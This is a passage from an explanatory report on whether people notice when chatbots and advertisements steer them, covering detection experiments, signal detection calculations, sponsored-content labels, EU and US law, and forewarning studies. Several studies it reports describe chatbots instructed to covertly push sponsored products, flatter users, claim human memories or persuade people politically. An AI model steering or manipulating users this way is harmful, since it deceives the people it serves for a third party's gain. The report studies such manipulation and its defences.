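Both shopping experiments asked a direct question after people had chosen a book, but the wording differed. Werner and colleagues asked whether the assistant had been trying to influence the participant's choice towards a particular book, which it had. Salvi and colleagues asked whether participants had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. This question is vaguer and sounds more like an accusation, so someone who thought the chatbot had pushed a book hard because it suited them could reasonably answer no. The experiments also differed in what participants knew and whether a correct answer could earn them money, so they can't show how much each difference affected the detection rates.

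A direct question can also create the suspicion it is supposed to measure. A participant who never wondered about the assistant during the chat may read the question, think back and realise that the assistant kept returning to one book. This recognition is real but comes too late to affect the choice. Werner and colleagues describe participants who notice the steering "when asked about it".

Asking people to name the promoted product filters out some of the guesses. In the Murakami experiment, 96.3% of those who said yes named the right book, but somebody guessing between two books would be right half the time. If k is the share of these people who really knew, then:

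k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.963, so k = 0.926

On this estimate, about 57% of all participants knew which book the assistant was promoting, so guessing accounts for little of the 61%. But participants could know which book the assistant favoured without knowing that it was steering them. An honest assistant would also have recommended *Kafka on the Shore* to a fantasy reader, who could have named it just as easily.

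Rating scales let people express doubt, but researchers then have to decide which ratings count as noticing. Fisher and colleagues' 54% includes everyone who thought their political chatbot was "likely" biased, and a stricter cut-off would have lowered it. Velez and colleagues compared average ratings instead, which requires no cut-off but doesn't show how many people noticed.

Detection rates are lowest when people have to report steering while it happens. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers scripted ten of its 28 replies to be manipulative. In one, the chatbot praised a hotel and gave one flat sentence to a nearby hotel that was cheaper and better rated. In others, it flattered the user or claimed to have human memories. Participants could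 flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten manipulative ones. They flagged flattery 4% of the time and claims to human experience, the type they caught most often, 14% of the time.

The manipulation was detectable. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 150 replies without knowing which ones the script had marked as manipulative. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 manipulative replies and in only 2 of the 99 ordinary ones. Unlike the participants, though, they had a list of definitions and were not planning a holiday while they read.

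Flagging probably undercounts noticing, because a person can recognise flattery and see no point in reporting it. The flagging rate also counts replies, whereas the figures in the table count people. The comparable figure is 20%, the share of participants who flagged at least one manipulative reply. But flagging does record a suspicion while it could still affect the decision.

Detection rates also depend on which manipulative design people are shown. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021), Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues showed 406 people in the UK ten screens from websites and apps, nine of which used a manipulative design. Participants saw each screen for 10 to 40 seconds and then described anything on it that might influence their behaviour. 84% correctly described the manipulation on a hotel page with messages such as "only 2 rooms left", but 14% did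 so on a file-sharing site that bundled several kinds of consent into one "I agree" button. The same people answered the same question about both screens, so a single percentage for how well people detect manipulation would mean little even if every researcher used the same method.

### Separating good judgement from suspicion

A detection rate alone doesn't show whether people recognise steering or suspect every chatbot. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, treats this as a problem with two parts. One is sensitivity, or how well people distinguish steering from honest advice. The other is how ready they are to say yes. The calculation needs a hit rate, which is the share of people who report steering when it is there, and a false-alarm rate, the share who report it when it isn't. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"):

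d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If people report steering equally often whether or not it is there, d′ is 0.

Imagine a trusting shopper who reports 31% of steering assistants and 7% of honest ones, and a wary shopper who reports 69% of steering assistants and 31% of honest ones. The wary shopper catches more than twice as much steering, but d′ is 1 for both of them. They are equally good at telling the difference, and the wary one simply says yes more readily. A second formula measures that readiness:

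c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

A higher c means more reluctance to say yes. It is 1 for the trusting shopper and 0 for the wary one.

Every assistant in Werner and colleagues' experiment was steering, so there is no false-alarm rate, and nobody can calculate d′ for the 61%. It would be about 1.6, which is respectable, if 10% of people would have accused a neutral assistant of steering, but about 0.3 if 50% would have.

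### A worked example from the bookshop

Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study allows a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, because one version was a search page on which nothing argued for any book. The headline score for that version, 2.9%, makes false alarms look very rare, but people who named the wrong books add little to it. Dividing the score by the average accuracy of everyone who reported bias, 24.4%, gives about 12% as the share who reported bias. The exact figure is 11.7%, or 47 of 402 people.

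With 11.7% as the false-alarm rate, the calculation for the two chats that hid their sponsorship is:

persuasive chat: d′ = z(22.3%) − z(11.7%) = −0.76 − (−1.19) = 0.43

covert chat: d′ = z(14.6%) − z(11.7%) = −1.05 − (−1.19) = 0.14

Under the usual assumptions, d′ also gives the chance that someone who saw one steered and one unsteered session could tell which was which. This is about 62% for the persuasive chat and about 54% for the covert chat, while guessing would give 50%. Given sampling error alone, the true d′ could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 for the persuasive chat and from about −0.1 to 0.4 for the covert one. So people could barely detect the steering in the persuasive chat, and may have been unable to detect it at all in the covert one.

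This is only an illustration, because the search page put two sponsored books at the top of every page without a label, so some of the 47 people may have been right. Probably few were, since they named sponsored books hardly more often than chance would predict. People may also judge a search page and a chatbot by different standards. The neutral chat, where 10.7% reported bias, is a closer match, although it also listed the sponsored book first. Using it as the baseline gives d′ values of 0.48 and 0.19, much the same as with the search page. Each person also gave only one answer. If some people report bias readily and others rarely do, pooling their answers makes d′ look smaller than it is for a typical individual.

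The same method helps explain why people noticed the political chatbots so much more often. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of people noticed bias in a biased chatbot and 15% reported it in the neutral one, so d′ was about 1.1. But they were also readier to say yes, with a c of about 0.5, compared with about 1.0 in the persuasive bookshop chat. If the bookshop's customers had been equally ready to say yes, but no better at telling the difference, about 40% would have reported bias instead of 22%. Readiness would then account for roughly half of the gap between 22% and 54%. Perhaps people were readier to say yes because they expect bias in politics, or because "likely yes" is an easy answer to give.

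False alarms matter outside the laboratory too. Suppose that one in ten shopping assistants steers its users as the persuasive chat did, the other nine are honest, and people report bias at the bookshop's rates. For every 1,000 conversations, 22 people would correctly report steering and 105 would accuse an honest assistant. Only about 17% of the complaints would be justified, so a regulator who relied on them would mostly investigate companies that had done nothing wrong.

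### Whether people who notice are moved less

Detection rates would matter less if noticing the steering did not change what people do. Werner and colleagues found that the steering still clearly shifted the choices of participants who noticed it (p < 0.001), with only weak evidence that it shifted them less than those who didn't notice. Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed political bias moved towards the chatbot's side about as far as people who didn't.

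*AI Watchdog* also suggests that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate. Participants rarely flagged flattery and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time. They flagged claims to human experience more than three times as often, but still went along 73% of the time. People who were better at telling true news from false flagged manipulative replies slightly more often (a correlation of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match), but they followed the chatbot about as often as everyone else. People who trusted AI more, however, followed the chatbot more (0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation afterwards (−0.33). These correlations are weak to moderate, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues present them as exploratory.

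### Why these comparisons don't show cause

An experiment can give a badly wrong answer about whether noticing protects people if researchers simply divide participants into those who noticed the steering and those who didn't, then compare its effect in each group. An invented version of the Murakami experiment shows how this can happen.

Suppose 100 people use an assistant promoting *Kafka on the Shore* and another 100 use one promoting *Norwegian Wood*. In each group, 20 people already want *Kafka*, 20 already want *Norwegian Wood*, and 60 have no preference. People with a preference always buy the book they want, and they notice the steering only when it goes against that preference. People with no preference always buy the promoted book, even though half of them notice the steering.

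| | Chose *Kafka* when the assistant promoted it | Chose *Kafka* when it promoted *Norwegian Wood* | Apparent effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 points |
| Didn't notice | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100 points |

Noticing had no effect on anyone, but this comparison makes it seem to cut the effect of the steering by four fifths. Random assignment made the two groups of 100 alike, but the people who noticed differ between the groups. They include the 20 fans of *Norwegian Wood* in the group whose assistant promoted *Kafka*, and the 20 fans of *Kafka* in the other group.

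Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that dividing or adjusting data by something the experiment itself could have affected can cause an error of any size, in either direction. They imagine an experiment on whether civics classes make students more likely to vote. A researcher who compares only the students with little interest in politics after the classes might conclude that the classes reduce voting. Students who are still uninterested after taking the classes are especially hard to reach, while the uninterested students who had no classes include many whom the classes would have made interested. Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals.

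It is realistic to assume that people notice steering against their taste, since Jakesch and colleagues' participants noticed a slanted writing assistant more often when they disagreed with it. Other distortions are possible in a chat. When a Murakami participant said they would probably prefer *Norwegian Wood*, the assistant promoting *Kafka* agreed that it was a fine choice and then argued for *Kafka*. People who resist therefore get more arguments, which gives them more to notice. If those arguments work, the people who noticed may look easier to persuade than they would have been after an ordinary conversation. Participants also made their choice before they were asked about noticing, so the choice may have affected their answer. Someone who has just followed the assistant's advice may not want to think that it influenced them.

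So the weak sign of protection in Werner and colleagues' experiment may not reflect protection, and Fisher and colleagues' finding of no difference doesn't show that noticing is useless. The finding that steering still worked on people who noticed it is more reliable. If people mostly notice steering when they disagree with it, those who notice should be the hardest to sway, yet the assistant still swayed them.

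Asking people about their suspicions before they choose would at least keep the choice from influencing their answer, but the question might make them suspicious. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between asking a question before the treatment, which can change how people react to it, and asking afterwards, which can distort the comparison between groups.

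A better test is to make a random group of people notice and see whether they choose differently. The labelled version of the bookshop comes close to this. Compared with the persuasive chat, it raised the share of people who noticed bias by 17.6 percentage points and lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7. If the label and warning worked only by making people notice, noticing changed the choice of about one in three of the extra people who noticed (5.7 / 17.6). But the 5.7-point fall is so uncertain that the true proportion could be anything from none to nearly nine in ten. The label may also have affected people who answered no to the question about bias. In *AI Watchdog*, alerts during the conversation made people follow the chatbot less without making them flag more replies, so people can resist without reporting that they noticed anything.

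### Knowing about manipulation and still following it

Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues instead asked survey participants how susceptible they thought they were. Before seeing the ten screens, participants rated how far website design influences their own choices. Most agreed that it does, though they thought it influenced other people more and were less worried for themselves. After seeing all the screens and reading what was manipulative about them, they rated how likely each one was to influence them.

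People who strongly agreed at the start that design influences them rated themselves as more likely to give in to these particular screens, so general awareness did not make people feel less susceptible. One participant wrote of video streaming and hotel booking, "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it".

Participants who recognised more of the designs rated themselves as slightly less susceptible to them. Each additional design recognised was associated with a total susceptibility score 0.58 points lower, on a scale from −18 to 18, so someone who recognised all nine would score about five points lower than someone who recognised none. However, these scores are self-assessments, and people who have just done well at spotting tricks may feel immune when they are not. In addition, the survey concerned websites, where anyone who looks closely enough can see the manipulative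 button or message on the screen.

Recognising manipulation may not be enough to protect people, perhaps because it doesn't give them the facts they need to choose. Of the nine designs, people recognised the manipulation on the hotel page most often, yet they rated that page the second most likely to influence them. A traveller who sees that "only 2 rooms left" is a sales tactic still doesn't know whether the rooms will be gone by tomorrow, and booking now may be sensible. Similarly, if the woman with the cat noticed that the shopping assistant was pushing the Tarn, she would learn something about the retailer's motives, but not that the Pell costs $95 and picks up cat hair just as well.

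## Labels that say "Sponsored"

Suppose the retailer had put the word "Sponsored" next to the Tarn 3. To benefit from the label, the woman with the cat would have to see it, understand that somebody had paid, connect the payment with the praise she was reading, and take it into account when she chose. People drop out at every step, and the losses multiply:

share who use the label = see it × understand it × connect it with the message × act on it

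Each factor after the first is a share of the people who got through the previous step. If 70% of the people who reached each step got through it, 24% would use the label. Newspapers and search engines labelled advertising long before chatbots did, so most of the evidence about where people drop out comes from them.

### Sponsored articles

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments on labels by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 242 people read a web page with two stories, one of which was an advertisement that quoted an executive of an invented company. The advertisement's label had one of four wordings and appeared at the top, middle or bottom of the page. Only 17 people (7%) identified the story as advertising.

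Readers were seven times more likely to recognise the advertisement if the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it said something like "brand voice" or "presented by". The ratio is shaky because only 17 readers recognised it, roughly 15 with the clearer labels and 2 with the vaguer ones. But the direction makes sense, since a reader can't tell from "brand voice" that anyone paid for the content.

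The second experiment tracked readers' eyes. 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle, and 60% when it was at the bottom. Wojdynski and Evans found that this difference in attention helped explain why the label's position affected recognition. Perhaps readers go straight to the headline and skip whatever is above it.

Only 17% of the people in the eye-tracking experiment recognised the advertisement. If equal numbers saw the label in each position, about 63% looked at it, and at most 27% of those recognised the advertisement. That would mean more people looked at the label and still missed the advertisement than never looked at the label.

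Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, tested label designs on a representative sample of 800 US adults. Of these, 738 read an article about mobile banking that carried a label as paid content from Bank of America. The rest read the same article with a reporter's byline and an ordinary display advertisement. Overall, 9% of those who saw the labelled version recognised it as advertising. The design of the label made a difference:

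| Feature of the label | Recognised the article as advertising |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Small, pale grey text | 5.5% |
| Larger text in a red box | 11.0% |
| No sponsor's logo | 6.6% |
| Sponsor's logo | 10.5% |

The effects of wording and prominence are statistically significant, but the evidence for an effect of the logo is weaker. Clearer wording more than tripled recognition, but 88% of readers who saw the clearest wording still did not recognise the advertisement.

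Amazeen and Wojdynski first asked whether there had been any advertising on the page, and 48% of all participants said yes. They then asked where it was and why it seemed like advertising, and counted people as having recognised the ad only if they mentioned the article or the page as a whole. The yes-or-no question alone would have given a recognition rate about five times as high. Many readers apparently thought of advertising as something beside the article. In an earlier experiment by Wojdynski, some readers mistook a label with a logo for a banner advertisement. They noticed the label and understood that it concerned advertising, but did not connect it with the article.

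The 9% may be somewhat too low, because some readers who knew the bank had paid for the article might have taken "advertising" to mean only banners. Younger and better-educated people recognised the article as advertising more often.

Publishers have some reason not to want better labels. People who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. Recognition was not randomly assigned, so sceptical readers may have been more likely both to recognise the advertisement and to distrust the publisher. But a publisher that believes recognition lowers its credibility will be tempted to keep its labels discreet. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers could recognise the content too easily.

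### Search advertisements

People use search engines every day, and the advertisements in them have had labels for years. *Users' Understanding of Search Engine Advertisements* (Lewandowski, 2017) reports on a research firm's December 2013 survey of 1,000 people representative of German internet users. About 91% rated their own Google skills as good or very good, and 81% knew that Google makes money from advertising. The participants then saw screenshots of results pages and had to mark either the advertisements or the unpaid results.

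Only 1.3% of participants marked everything correctly in all the tasks. On the easiest complete page, for a search about taxes, 35% did so, and on the most complicated, for laptops, 7.6% did. This standard is strict, because one missed advertisement counts as a failure. Another 9.6% of participants marked nothing incorrectly but left some results unmarked. Still, participants had instructions to look for advertising, unlike someone who just wants to buy a laptop.

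Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021), in *Misplaced trust?*, used a more forgiving score in a survey of 2,012 German users in early 2020. They first explained that website owners can pay Google to appear at the top, and then scored each person's markings:

score = (advertisements correctly marked − other results wrongly marked) / advertisements on the page

Someone who found three of four advertisements but also marked one unpaid result would score 0.5. The average was 0.51 for people who mainly used Google and 0.56 for those who preferred another search engine. On one simple page with four advertisements, about a fifth of the people using large screens said there were none. The score can't be compared with the share who got everything right, so it can't show whether people improved after 2013, but it does show that many people still miss advertisements just after someone has explained them.

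Lewandowski also tested whether labels change what people choose. Participants imagined that they had searched for a calamari recipe, and picked the results they would click on. Everybody saw the same results in the same order, but for a random half, the first two had yellow shading and a label marking them as advertisements. The effect can be compared between the 96 people whom Lewandowski classed as able to recognise advertisements in the marking tasks and everyone else:

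| Share who chose the first result | Without the label | With the label | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to recognise advertisements | 64.4% | 21.6% | 43 points |
| Everyone else | 58.0% | 40.3% | 18 points |

The label also deterred people who couldn't reliably find advertisements, but less than half as much as it deterred those who could. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as education, so skill may not explain the whole gap. Claiming to know about advertisements was less useful than being able to find them. Among people who saw the label, those who said it was possible to tell paid results from unpaid ones chose the first result slightly more often than those who said it wasn't.

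The recipes labeled "Sponsored" were ordinary search results, so people gained nothing by avoiding them. Ideally, people would compare a sponsored product with the others more carefully, and counting how many avoid it doesn't measure that.

The yellow shading also made these labels fairly easy to see. Schultheiß and Lewandowski note that Google changed its labels repeatedly over the years and made them more subtle. Search companies usually earn money when someone clicks an ad. Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017) point out in *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* that this may tempt the companies to blur the line between paid and unpaid results.

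### Whether a label changes opinions or decisions

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) is the largest summary of this research. It combines results from 61 papers on product placement, blogs, advertising games and similar content to estimate the average effect of a disclosure. It includes only studies that compared content with and without a disclosure, which excludes the experiments by Wojdynski and Evans because every version of their article had a label.

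On average, disclosures made people more likely to recognise sponsored content and understand its persuasive purpose. They also increased negative reactions such as scepticism, lowered opinions of the brand, and made the message or its source less credible. But Eisend and colleagues found no significant effect on people's intention to buy the product or otherwise act in the brand's favour. This result does not rule out an effect, either on average or in particular cases.

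Eisend and colleagues also separated two kinds of persuasion knowledge that a label can activate, recognising that something is advertising and understanding that it is meant to influence you. In their statistical model, only recognition went with better memory for the brand. Lower opinions of the brand went with understanding, and recognition did not itself lower them. So a label that people notice but don't think about might mainly help them remember the advertiser. The model relies on correlations between people's responses, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the comparison between labelled and unlabelled content.

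The practical advice from this research is mostly about helping people see and understand the label. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, recommend showing a disclosure for at least three seconds and explaining any logo in words. In the 21 studies they reviewed, few people were aware of disclosures, but those who were tended to use their persuasion knowledge.

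### Labels and placement in chatbots

OpenAI says it labels the advertisements below ChatGPT's answers as sponsored and separates them visually from the text. In October 2025, Google began grouping text advertisements on its search pages under a larger "Sponsored results" heading that stays visible as the user scrolls. This heading could help with the problem that Wojdynski and Evans found with labels at the top of a page, because a reader who skips it at first gets another chance to see it.

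A separate box below the answer is more like a display advertisement than a sponsored article, so the 7% and 9% recognition rates probably don't apply to it. Those rates are more relevant to promotion inside an answer, where the labels in Tang and colleagues' chatbot and Salvi and colleagues' bookshop also failed to alert many people.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where people prefer an advertisement to appear. The researchers matched each of 258 real chatbot conversations with an advertisement and placed it before the answer, early in the answer, late in the answer or after it, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. In one conversation, the user had asked for an introduction to the Booking app and its advantages. An advertisement for Expedia, a rival, appeared either straight after the opening sentence or after the full list of Booking's advantages.

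Twelve students and researchers compared the placements two at a time, once without a label and once with the advertisement marked "Sponsored". Ai and colleagues turned their overall preferences into scores that add up to 1, so four equally popular positions would each score 0.25:

| Position of the advertisement | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
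| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

The scores also give the chance that someone who has a preference between two positions will choose the first:

chance of preferring position 1 = score 1 / (score 1 + score 2)

Without a label, people preferred an advertisement late in the answer to one at the end about 56% of the time (0.352 / 0.633). With a label, they preferred the end about 59% of the time (0.364 / 0.616). The label therefore reversed the preference, though neither was strong. Perhaps people read an unlabelled advertisement as part of the answer but find a labelled one intrusive unless the answer is already complete.

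These results show which versions participants preferred, not whether they could detect an advertisement. The participants knew that every version contained one and had to copy out its text as an attention check, so they did not need to recognise it unaided. Nobody measured whether the advertisement influenced them.

The two goals can conflict. People found an advertisement before the answer easy to see, but liked that position least. They liked advertisements inside the answer best, so a company that followed this preference without labelling its advertisements would put them where a busy user may be least likely to recognise them.

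A company also couldn't safely replace human testers with language models. Seven of the eight leading models that Ai and colleagues tested preferred the advertisement at the end, whether or not it had a label. Even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its judgements when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

### What the label leaves unmarked

In LLMAdBench, a label could cover the whole advertisement, because it was a separate passage and the rest of the answer was the same without it. The Tarn's promotion is harder to label. If the assistant wrote "Tarn 3 (Sponsored)", the woman would know that somebody had paid for the product to appear, but not that the payment had also affected the order of the products, the warm description of the brush, the missing prices and the remark that the Pell is "a more basic alternative".

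The remark about the Pell would be especially hard to label. Nobody has paid to promote the Pell, so a "Sponsored" label next to it would be wrong, although the remark exists because of the Tarn's commission. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, hedged or flat descriptions of unsponsored books predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored ones. Only the sponsored books had labels, so the part of the sales pitch that best predicted choices was unlabeled.

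A partial label might even make the rest of the answer seem more trustworthy. If the Tarn is marked as sponsored and the Pell isn't, the woman could reasonably infer that the assistant is being neutral about the Pell. This is a guess about how people read labels, but a simple test would be to ask them how much they trust the description of an unlabelled product beside a labelled one.

Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2023), in *Commercialized Generative AI*, give examples in which it is hard to tell where the advertisement begins. They asked chatbots to work products into existing texts, and three people rated how unobtrusive the results were. The models of the time did badly when the subject had nothing to do with the brand. One turned a summary of a Turkish election into a passage about Nike. But a cake recipe changed to include a tablespoon of Nescafé instant coffee granules received the top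 score. The brand is an ingredient and part of the method, so removing the advertisement would also change the cake. A label beside the word "Nescafé" would disclose that the brand had paid, but the cook still wouldn't know whether the original recipe needed coffee.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to avoid the problem. The chatbot writes an answer without any advertising, and a separate system then inserts finished advertisements between its sentences without changing them. The company can check each advertisement in advance and mark exactly where it begins and ends. Many users may dislike even this arrangement. In a survey of 48 people that Xu and colleagues ran in April 2025, 65% considered advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% acceptable.

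The design also works only if the first answer is independent. An operator could mark every inserted advertisement and still use the system prompt to favour its commercial partners in the supposedly neutral text. The user would then see accurate labels on an answer that was biased elsewhere.

A broader disclosure would cover the whole conversation. It might say, "The maker of the Tarn pays us a commission, and we have told this assistant to recommend it." The woman would then know about the instruction as well as the payment, but she would still have to work out which sentences the instruction had affected and by how much. When Greubel and colleagues told participants about a bank's interest in the funds its chatbot promoted, the chatbot influenced them just as much as it did without the disclosure.

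### Whether disclosure can backfire

Research on human advisers suggests that disclosure might leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had participants estimate the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, others if it was high.

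Advisers of the second kind exaggerated more when they knew that the estimators would learn about this interest, raising their average suggestion from about $20 to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice more heavily than they did without the disclosure, but not enough to offset the increase. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that the advisers may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate, or may have felt freer to exaggerate because the estimators had fair warning.

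*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt, and some people also felt obliged to help the adviser earn money. The pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

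One good reply to this research is that the advisers with the coin jar could not get rid of their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), and more of them avoided a conflict if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A shop that had to disclose commissions might similarly choose to advertise an assistant that takes none. Sah's later work also suggests that disclosure can make advisers less biased when their profession has a strong norm of putting the client first, because it reminds them of the norm.

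The reasons disclosure can backfire apply only partly to chatbots. A shopper can ignore a chatbot's advice in private, come back the next day and insult nobody. Sah and her colleagues found less pressure to follow advice under roughly these conditions. The first danger is more plausible, although it comes from the operator rather than the chatbot. Once the retailer has labelled the Tarn as sponsored, its managers may decide that customers have been warned and write a more forceful system prompt.

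The bookshop experiment could not have detected this danger, because the chatbots in the persuasive and labelled versions had the same instruction to push. The small and uncertain fall in sponsored choices therefore shows what a label and a warning might do if the company doesn't react to them. To test for the danger, researchers would have to tell the people who write the prompts whether customers will see a label.

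### What the law requires

In the United States, the main rule is a general ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC's 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements applies the ban to advertising that consumers could mistake for independent content. The rule depends on what consumers understand, not on the technology, so in principle it covers promotion inside a chatbot's answer. Xu and colleagues (2026) also read the statement as requiring chatbot companies to label their advertisements.

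The FTC's guide for businesses, also from 2015, recommends clear terms such as "Ad" or "Paid advertisement". It warns that "Presented by" and "Sponsored by" may suggest that a company paid for the content without influencing it. This is consistent with the experiments on wording. The guide also recommends placing the label in front of or above an article's headline, which is less consistent with the eye-tracking results, where only 40% of readers looked at a label at the top.

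In a May 2023 post, FTC staff attorney Michael Atleson wrote that people should know if a chatbot's answer is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. This describes the shopping assistant well, but a staff post is not a binding rule, and the FTC's leadership has changed since then.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is more specific. For each advertisement, online platforms must make clear that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. They must also give users meaningful information about the main criteria for choosing who sees it. A platform that followed these rules would tell users more than the word "Sponsored" does.

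It is less certain that the duty covers chatbots. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information supplied by its users and spreads it to the public at their request. A marketplace with many independent sellers fits this definition, but a chatbot that answers each user privately fits it less clearly. A retailer that sells only its own stock is probably not a platform, even if its website has a shopping assistant.

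Such a retailer would still have to obey the EU's older rules on unfair commercial practices, which forbid businesses from hiding paid advertising or payment for a higher ranking in a consumer's online search results. The wording of the rule fits a list of products better than a paragraph of friendly advice, but a court could decide that "I have a small flat and a cat" is a search and that the assistant's reply is a ranking. In that case, the commission on the Tarn would need a clear disclosure.

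Both the act's definition of advertising and the rule on rankings depend on payment. If a model favours its developer's products because of its training, nobody has paid for an advertisement, so the company has nothing to label under these rules. The general bans on misleading consumers might still apply, but a regulator would first have to show that the answers were biased.

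## Warnings and training before the conversation

The woman with the cat sees a "Sponsored" label only when she is already reading about the Tarn. Someone could also warn her, before she types anything, that the conversation may involve an attempt to persuade her. Psychologists call this forewarning. A longer approach, called inoculation, gives people practice resisting weakened examples of a tactic. A school or a consumer group could offer both, since neither requires the retailer to admit that it takes a commission.

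### How forewarning works

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined the results of experiments dating back to the early 1960s. In a typical one, researchers told participants that they would hear an argument for a view they opposed, presented the argument, and compared their opinions with those of people who heard it without a warning. Across 17 experiments, the warned participants ended up 0.38 standard deviations less favourable to the argument than the unwarned ones. If answers follow a bell curve, the average warned participant was less persuaded than about 65% of the unwarned participants. The argument still had some effect on warned participants. In seven experiments, they ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the view they had heard than people who received neither a warning nor an argument.

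In another 20 experiments, researchers measured opinions after the warning but before the argument. On average, people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the view they were about to hear. They moved further when they expected an expert, and the shift largely disappeared when the researchers cancelled the argument. Wood and Quinn suggest that people change their opinions in advance so that they won't feel gullible later. The shift did not last once people had heard the argument.

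Resistance depended on whether people were thinking about the subject. Six experiments compared topics that affected participants directly with topics that did not. For example, researchers told some students that their university would introduce a new final exam immediately, and others that it would do so years later. Warnings reduced the argument's effect by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic affected people directly and by 0.01 when it did not. Warnings gave no protection in three experiments that distracted participants between the warning and the argument. Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning works mainly by making people rehearse their own arguments. Warnings that only mentioned an intention to persuade worked about as well as those that named the topic and the side.

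A shopper may benefit less from this. The arguments in these experiments attacked views that participants already held, but the woman has no opinion of the Tarn to defend. She would also start describing her flat and cat right after reading the warning, which might distract her much as the experimenters' tasks did participants. Wood and Quinn recommend warnings that also urge people to think carefully about the subject.

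### A warning about chatbots

The best evidence on forewarning and chatbots comes from two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In a general warning of fewer than 60 words, participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have other motives. The warning added that people can "prompt" a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively and stress one side.

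In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used factual arguments with some and emotional appeals with others. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions about housing and decided whether $100 should go to an organisation that works against gentrification or one that promotes mixed-use housing and zoning reform. In the second, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage or keep the death penalty for murder. The chatbots argued against each person's existing view. If the person was near the middle of the scale, the software chose a side at random.

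Some participants in the second experiment read a more specific warning. It began with the general text and then revealed whether the chatbot had instructions to make them agree or disagree with the question.

| Experiment | Warning | Effect on opinion change, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | 1.8 points smaller |
| Fifteen issues | General | 3.2 points smaller |
| Fifteen issues | General, plus the side the chatbot would argue | 3.5 points smaller |

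The first result is clear (p = 0.001), while the other two are close to the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.053 and 0.046). Naming the chatbot's side added no significant benefit (p = 0.86), which agrees with the older experiments.

Putting both experiments together, Orchinik and Rand estimate that a warning reduced opinion change by 48.1%, with a margin of error from 36.8% to 59.5%. When they combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points. People without a warning moved 8.42 points on average, so this looks more like a quarter than a half:

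2.06 / 8.42 ≈ 24%

The 24% is only a rough check, because the two methods weight the results differently and the 8.42 is very uncertain (anywhere from 0.5 to 16.3). But the percentage method may overstate the warning's effect. The second experiment had 45 combinations of topic and warning condition, with only about 27 people in each. If a small unwarned group happens to move unusually far, the warning seems to prevent a larger share of the movement. That estimate also looks more precise, so it gets more weight in the average.

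Another problem is that people with strong opinions often give a milder answer the second time they are asked, even if nobody has argued with them. Because the chatbots argued against those opinions, this shift looks like persuasion that the warning failed to prevent, which could make the warning seem weaker than it was. The experiments show that the warning weakened the chatbots' influence, but it is less certain that the warning halved it.

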